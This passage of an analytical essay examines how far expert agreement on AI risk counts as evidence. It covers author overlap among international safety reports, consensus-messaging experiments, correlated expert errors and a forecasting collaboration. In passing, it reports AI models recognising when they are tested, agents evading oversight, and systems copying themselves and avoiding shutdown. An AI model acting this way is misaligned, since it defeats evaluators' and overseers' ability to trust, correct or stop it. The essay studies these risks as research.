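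They examined four activities through which this community forms its beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the community's forums. Such students end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can present the same ideas to very different audiences.

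*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns, based on the study, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that by building an intellectual ecosystem outside universities, these researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults.

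According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety in 2022. Neither of the 2023 statements existed yet. If members of one community write and sign a letter, award the grants and apply for them, the letter may record a decision they had in effect already made rather than prompt a new one.

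Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works but don't measure how much of any policy is due to it. Their account fits the red lines call and the superintelligence statement less well, because many of the signatories came from well outside this community and some were its critics.

### Swedish opinion pages after ChatGPT

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied how Swedish newspapers debated AI. They searched the opinion and debate sections of leading papers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023, found 318 pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Because these were opinion articles, the findings don't directly apply to news reports. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided the articles among themselves and recorded whether each one's main argument was about a short-term risk, a long-term risk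 (hypothetical or existential) or no risk.

| Written by | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

The figures for some groups differ by one or two from the totals that Bruinsma and colleagues give elsewhere, but the pattern is clear enough. Academics wrote most of the articles about long-term risk, while politicians and computer scientists wrote none. One mathematician wrote all four of the long-term articles by mathematicians.

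The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release and more than two months before the pause letter, so the letter can't have started the increase. Most of the growth was in articles about short-term risks, while articles about long-term risks increased less. This gives little support to the criticism that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, at least in the coverage studied. But eleven articles are too few to show whether a particular statement made a difference. The coders also split the articles between them, so it is unknown how often they would have disagreed.

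### The gateway belief model

People who publicise expert agreement usually assume that it changes minds. The best-known theory of how this might work comes from climate communication. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed that a message such as "97% of climate scientists agree" first raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree. This higher estimate, the "gateway" belief, strengthens the person's beliefs that climate change is happening and that people are causing it, and makes them more worried. Those changes then increase support for action.

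They tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who answered questions on scales from 0 to 100 before and after seeing either a consensus message or unrelated material. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points. They linked this rise to support for action by measuring how closely a change in each belief went with a change in the next. Multiplying their coefficients along every path gives about 0.04 points of extra support for each point of perceived agreement. Even if every step in the model is causal, a single message would therefore raise support by only about half a point.

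Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017) that the experiment hadn't shown even that. Ten groups had seen some version of the message, and an eleventh had read items such as an article about a *Star Wars* cartoon series. Kahan compared the ten groups directly with the eleventh, which the original paper had done only for perceived agreement. Among people who saw the message, support for action was 2.5 points higher and belief in climate change was 1.3 points higher, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The later steps of the model rested on correlations. People who raised their estimate of agreement also tended to become more worried, but that doesn't show that one change caused the other.

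The criticism of the method is sound, but Kahan's comparison can't show that the message has no effect. Only one of the eleven groups was a control, so the uncertainty range for the 2.5-point gap is about −2 to +7 points. That range includes zero, the model's estimate of half a point, and effects many times larger.

Larger studies have since narrowed the dispute. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), whose team included van der Linden, tested a consensus message with 10,527 participants. The message raised participants' estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations but their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10, and it had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate experts see a crisis had no further effect. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put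 a consensus message inside a news article and found that it changed readers' estimates of agreement but no other attitude to climate change.

Other results support the model more. A preregistered replication in China, *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), found consensus messages useful for building public support, especially among people who felt less affected by global warming. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* found an indirect effect on people's own beliefs about both climate change and the safety of genetically modified food. Together, the experiments show that people readily accept a figure for what experts think but adjust their own views much less. The change may not last. Kahan cites an experiment in which the effect on beliefs had disappeared six months later.

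### Does it work for AI risk?

The closest published test for AI used messages about its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages raised perceived agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and so indirectly increased support for AI research. Messages saying that experts fear a catastrophe may well work differently.

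*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a small poll by AI Impacts. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. The argument from expert opinion did worse than any other at raising their estimates.

A reader's comment under the post suggests why. The argument put the experts' estimate at around 5%, but the participants' median was 11% before they read anything, so a typical participant who trusted the experts should lower their estimate. If that explanation is right, the participants did listen to expert opinion, and publicising the survey median could make the public less worried. The poll is too rough to settle this. It had only about 45 people per argument in the main round, and one of the eleven arguments, a dummy about AI making music,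 produced results much like those of the real ones.

Extinction may also be a poor subject for winning public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The test didn't vary the degree of expert agreement, so it can't show whether a list of famous signatories would have helped.

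### What would a convincing test need?

A good test would compare what people did after receiving a document with what similar people did without it. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a Czech field study close to this design, in which people who learned how widely doctors trusted COVID-19 vaccines were more likely to get vaccinated. A change in behaviour is much better evidence than a higher score on a questionnaire.

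To test a report's effect on governments, an organiser could send its summary to a randomly chosen half of legislators' offices, then compare the two halves' questions, amendments and votes over a period fixed in advance. There is little earlier work to build on. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, notes that relatively few studies cover political elites. The design would work only for a document that most legislators hadn't already heard of, which now rules out the extinction statement.

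To test whether a report affected a law, someone would have to search successive drafts for wording that could only have come from the report. Interviews with the drafters would help if they covered what the drafters had planned before reading the report. Officials may overstate a report's influence, since scientific support makes a decision look better.

Researchers could use the differences between the two editions of the Singapore Consensus to test whether it has affected research and funding. The 2026 edition gave open-weight models their own section and dropped the sections on metrology and model organisms. Researchers could track papers and grants on these topics and on topics whose place did not change. They would need figures from well before 2025, because the added topics may already have been growing. If growth on those topics sped up only after publication, that would suggest the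 Consensus had an effect. The evidence would be stronger if the change appeared among funders and laboratories that did not help write the document, since they are less likely to have decided on the change beforehand.

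## When is expert agreement evidence?

Expert agreement is good evidence for an outsider if the experts know the subject, judge it independently of one another, and would be heard if they dissented. People who learn that climate scientists agree change their own views only slightly. That may be stubborn, but it can also be sensible, because agreement doesn't always meet these conditions. AI safety documents are usually weakest on independence.

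### Why an outsider can trust experts at all

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from the fact that nobody can check most of what they believe. Hardwig argued that a layperson can still be rational in believing a result they can't check, because having good reason to think that experts have good reasons for a belief is itself a good reason to hold it. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's best-known example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

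In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked whether an outsider should side with the larger group when experts disagree. The answer depends on how the members of that group formed their views. A guru's followers will agree with whatever the guru asserts, so their agreement is no further evidence that the guru is right.

When one expert has already asserted a claim, a second expert's agreement supports it only if the second expert would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. An expert who always follows the first would agree in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and an outsider's odds on the claim don't change. A fully independent expert who is right 80% of the time gives a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, which multiplies the odds by four. A reviewer who would accept 90% of true claims in a colleague's draft, but also 60% of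 false ones, multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Agreement from a partly dependent expert is therefore some evidence, as long as that expert would sometimes have objected.

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argued that a scientific community's agreement deserves credit only if the community has recognised places for criticism, responds to it, shares standards for judging it, and doesn't reserve authority for a few people. Boaz Miller's *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) adds that the people who agree should have varied backgrounds and that several lines of evidence should support their view. Otherwise, shared interests or prejudices might explain the agreement just as well as the claim's truth would.

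Expert agreement is stronger evidence in some documents than in others. People who sign an open letter can often see the famous names already on it, so later signatures partly reflect earlier ones. Respondents to the survey behind the claim about a 10% chance of extinction answered alone, so their answers are more independent, although many had probably read the same papers. Contributors to a synthesis report discuss a common draft, which helps them correct mistakes but also brings their views closer together.

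### How many independent opinions are there?

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 how quickly additional experts stop adding information when their errors are related. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Each expert's error has the same variance, *v*, which measures its typical squared size, and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of the experts' average is then *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent experts would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

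> *m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 experts and a correlation *r* of 0.2, the effective number of independent experts is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.8. Adding more experts hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 5.

| Correlation between any two experts' errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
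| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ten independent experts would therefore be more informative than a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that their estimates are weighted equally. Correlations can differ between pairs, since using the average over all pairs gives the same answer. Two camps of 50, with a correlation of 0.4 within each camp and none between them, amount to about 4.9 independent opinions. The formula also assumes that errors tend to cancel out. If all 100 experts rely on a test that reads ten points too high, their average will be about ten points too high even if they reason independently. The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to a sentence that a committee has negotiated.

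The most important assumption is that *r* measures the correlation between the experts' errors, not their opinions. Experts can agree because they are all right rather than because they share an error, so an outsider can't work out *r* from how much they agree. Measuring it would take many past forecasts with known results, and nobody has such a record for loss of control. The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration. The true value is probably above zero, since experts have made the same mistakes before, as Bengio admitted after o3's test results.

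Tucker and colleagues use "independence" in another sense, to mean freedom from governments and funders, and they see this as the source of the UN panel's value. The ties to AI companies' funders that Ahmed reported might push several members' errors in the same direction, which would raise *r*. But forty people with no conflicts of interest could still have highly correlated errors if they relied on the same few studies.

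### The same people and the same ideas

The contributor lists of the International AI Safety Report, the revised Singapore Consensus and the UN panel's output overlap, which suggests that the three are not separate confirmations of the same concerns.

| Person | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Steering committee | Co-chair |
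| Stephen Casper | Writer | Lead writer | |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific adviser to the chair | Lead writer | |
| Stephen Clare | Lead writer | Contributor | |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writer | Writing coordinator | |
| Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray | Chapter leads | Contributors | |
| Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Senior advisers | Steering committee | |
| Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir | Senior advisers | | Members |
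| Leslie Teo | | Contributor | Member |

Five of the report's 33 writers also contributed to the Singapore text, and four of the 14 people on the Singapore steering committee had a role in the report. Most contributors to each document worked on only that one, but those who worked on both often had an unusual amount of control over the wording.

The texts are related too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and modelled the structure of the Singapore Consensus on the report's 2025 edition. Both documents include the judgement that current systems could not cause a full loss of control. An official who read this judgement in the report in February and again in the Singapore text in July would have learned that the second group saw no reason to change it, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a fresh assessment.

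Mistakes can survive even when many experts contribute to a document. The Singapore Consensus describes the International AI Safety Report as "backed by 29 national governments", although those governments had only nominated advisers. The phrase remained even though several people who worked on the Singapore text knew the report's procedures firsthand. The text also repeatedly dates a paper by Bucknall and colleagues on cooperation between AI rivals to 2005, about twenty years too early, even though Bucknall was a contributor. The wrong date is trivial, but it shows that when more than 100 people comment on a text, they don't all check every line.

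The phrase "evidence dilemma" has also passed from one body to another. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used it in July 2026, and the panel's chapter on governance cites the International AI Safety Report as the source. The panel's executive summary has no references, so people who read only the summary could take the phrase for the panel's own conclusion. Bengio and colleagues had warned against acting too early as well as too late, but the summary mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late.

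In February, Bengio and colleagues listed three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. In September, Bengio gave nearly the same list on behalf of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but with "a misaligned goal" in place of a harmful propensity. The February list also covers systems that undermine control because somebody designed or instructed them to, whereas "a misaligned goal" suggests that the problem lies in the system.

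The September brief did add new evidence from the breach of Hugging Face's systems, which happened after February. That evidence is relevant to whether the three conditions can occur together, but it isn't a second opinion on whether they are the right three.

Definitions also carry assumptions from one document to the next. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel adapted its definition of AI from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, and that each revision made the people who build AI systems less visible. The criticism is only partly fair to the panel's July report, which, as Salvaggio acknowledges, also attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. But agreement among forty experts on a definition they largely inherited is weak evidence that the definition is good.

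### A small pool, with some sceptics in it

The overlap has an innocent explanation. Few people have studied loss of control closely, so anyone who assembles a panel on it will invite many of the same people. Excluding everyone who worked on an earlier report would make the panel more independent but less knowledgeable.

The UN panel covers many fields, but few of its members appear to specialise in AI safety. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists a physicist who analyses radiation in space and a specialist in children's rights online. Its short biographies mention AI safety or alignment for only two of the forty members, Qinghua Lu and Maximilian Nickel. This is certainly an undercount, since Bengio's biography mentions neither topic. Members with other specialities are valuable for a report that covers schools and farming, and they may ask questions that safety specialists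 have stopped asking. But on how an AI agent might evade oversight, most of them have to rely on a few colleagues, much as Hardwig's physicists did.

The International AI Safety Report involved other well-known sceptics besides Arvind Narayanan. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Narayanan, helped write the report's 2026 edition, and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey, was a senior adviser. Bristow and colleagues call such people "surprising validators", whose support carries weight because it is unexpected. If Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton both endorsed a sentence about extinction, that would be more informative than if Hinton and Bengio did.

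Because the sceptics contributed, the report is less likely to contain a claim they could easily have refuted. Their participation doesn't show that they endorsed any particular sentence, since under the disclaimer no contributor has to. The report would be much better evidence if readers knew which passages the sceptics had accepted.

Experts can reasonably agree because they have all read the same convincing experiments, but an outsider should then count the experiments instead of the experts. All three bodies warn that AI models can recognise when someone is testing them. Developers and outside evaluators have each found this in tests of different models, so the claim would be well supported even if only one body had reported it. No comparable set of experiments supports estimates of how likely a future loss of control is, so the overlap between authors is a much more serious problem for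 those estimates.

### Why do AI researchers disagree?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) set out to explain the disagreement rather than measure its size. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS. Others were doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts, or safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

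Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

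About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A joint declaration of concern could therefore collect signatures from people who think the risks are overstated.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract reports that only 21% "had heard of" the idea, which understates respondents' familiarity with it. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight. But 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine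 learning theory, so not knowing a specialist term doesn't prove that someone lacks expertise.

The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with safety terms, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

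The survey included a small test of the ignorance explanation. Respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the same statements again. Their views barely moved, and the effect was not statistically significant. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people got past that stage. Field published the results in 2025, and AI has since advanced enough that some of the figures have probably changed, such as the 42% who thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far off to worry about.

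### What happened when opponents worked together?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a much stronger treatment, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly what they disagree about. It recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it, choosing them because they disagreed strongly.

According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Over several weeks, the two groups discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds most. Neither group moved much towards the other.

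One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected that learning the answer to such a question would close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The study gave some evidence that the two sides had not simply misunderstood each other. They seemed to differ more in their general view of the world, including how quickly it changes and how much weight to give theoretical arguments about something unprecedented.

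Much of the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned is about timing, since their forecasts for the distant future were closer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. For a broader set of bad outcomes over that period, including a collapse in population or well-being, the median estimate was 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

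Twenty-two people can't represent the field, and the design makes it hard to separate expertise from opinion, because everybody in the concerned group was a specialist while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Whether a reader prefers the concerned group's 20% or the sceptics' 0.12% will depend on whether they trust knowledge of the subject or a record of accurate prediction. The exercise failed to bring the two sides to agreement, and the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers in its subtitle to the "limits of adversarial collaboration". But it did produce a list of observations that each side accepts as relevant, which a consensus text seldom contains.

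### Agreeing on what to do

People can support the same action for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. In the 1940s, for example, supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with opposed philosophies accepted the same list of rights without agreeing on why anyone has them.

Bristow and colleagues find that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both want better assessment of AI systems' effects. Both also seem to fear that design flaws will be harder to undo later. When different arguments lead to the same policy, a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Their agreement can therefore be better evidence for the policy than a single shared argument would be, though it isn't evidence for either side's account of the danger.

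The institute's two estimates show the limits of such agreement. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who weighs only the expected loss should accept it if it costs less than a tenth of the probability of catastrophe times the damage. The measure is then worth up to 2% of the damage if the probability is 20%, and up to 0.012% if it is 0.12%. Both groups should therefore support cheap measures, which might include compulsory incident reports, especially since these also help against ordinary failures. They will disagree about expensive ones, such as a long halt to development, however carefully a statement is worded.

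Published minority opinions are useful when disputes remain. A court's dissenting judges give their names and reasons, so readers know both the vote and the best case against the ruling. If an AI assessment did the same, other members' silence would also be more informative, because they could easily have objected. The International AI Safety Report's rules gave only government nominees a right to record dissent, and extending it to writers and senior advisers would take little effort. One person's dissent could get as much attention as the view of thirty others, so each dissent should state how many people support it and what evidence would change its supporters' minds.

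### Too early for consensus, or too late to wait?

A young field has good reasons not to seek agreement yet. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) illustrates this with the history of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study was wrong, but nearly thirty years passed before Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea. In Zollman's computer models, groups whose members all see each other's results reach agreement sooner but are wrong more often.

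A widely accepted list of priorities could have the same effect on AI safety. If funders follow the 2026 Singapore Consensus, there will be fewer people to find out whether the subjects that lost their sections mattered. Bristow and colleagues also warn that once people sort themselves into opposing camps, those with mixed views find it harder to speak for themselves. A consensus organised by one camp can speed up this sorting.

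Governments, however, can't postpone every decision until researchers agree, because leaving things as they are is also a decision. At the launch of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's July report, António Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The breaches that summer strengthened the case for not waiting. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders.

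Waiting might not produce the missing evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Some of that evidence can come only from trying a rule and recording the results, which favours measures that governments can reverse.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what researchers should study and the other is about what officials should do. Officials can act without a consensus if they have a range of estimates, the reasons behind the highest and lowest, and a list of measures worth taking even if the lowest estimate is right. But when a single document has to both describe the science and justify a policy, its writers have a reason to understate the disagreement.
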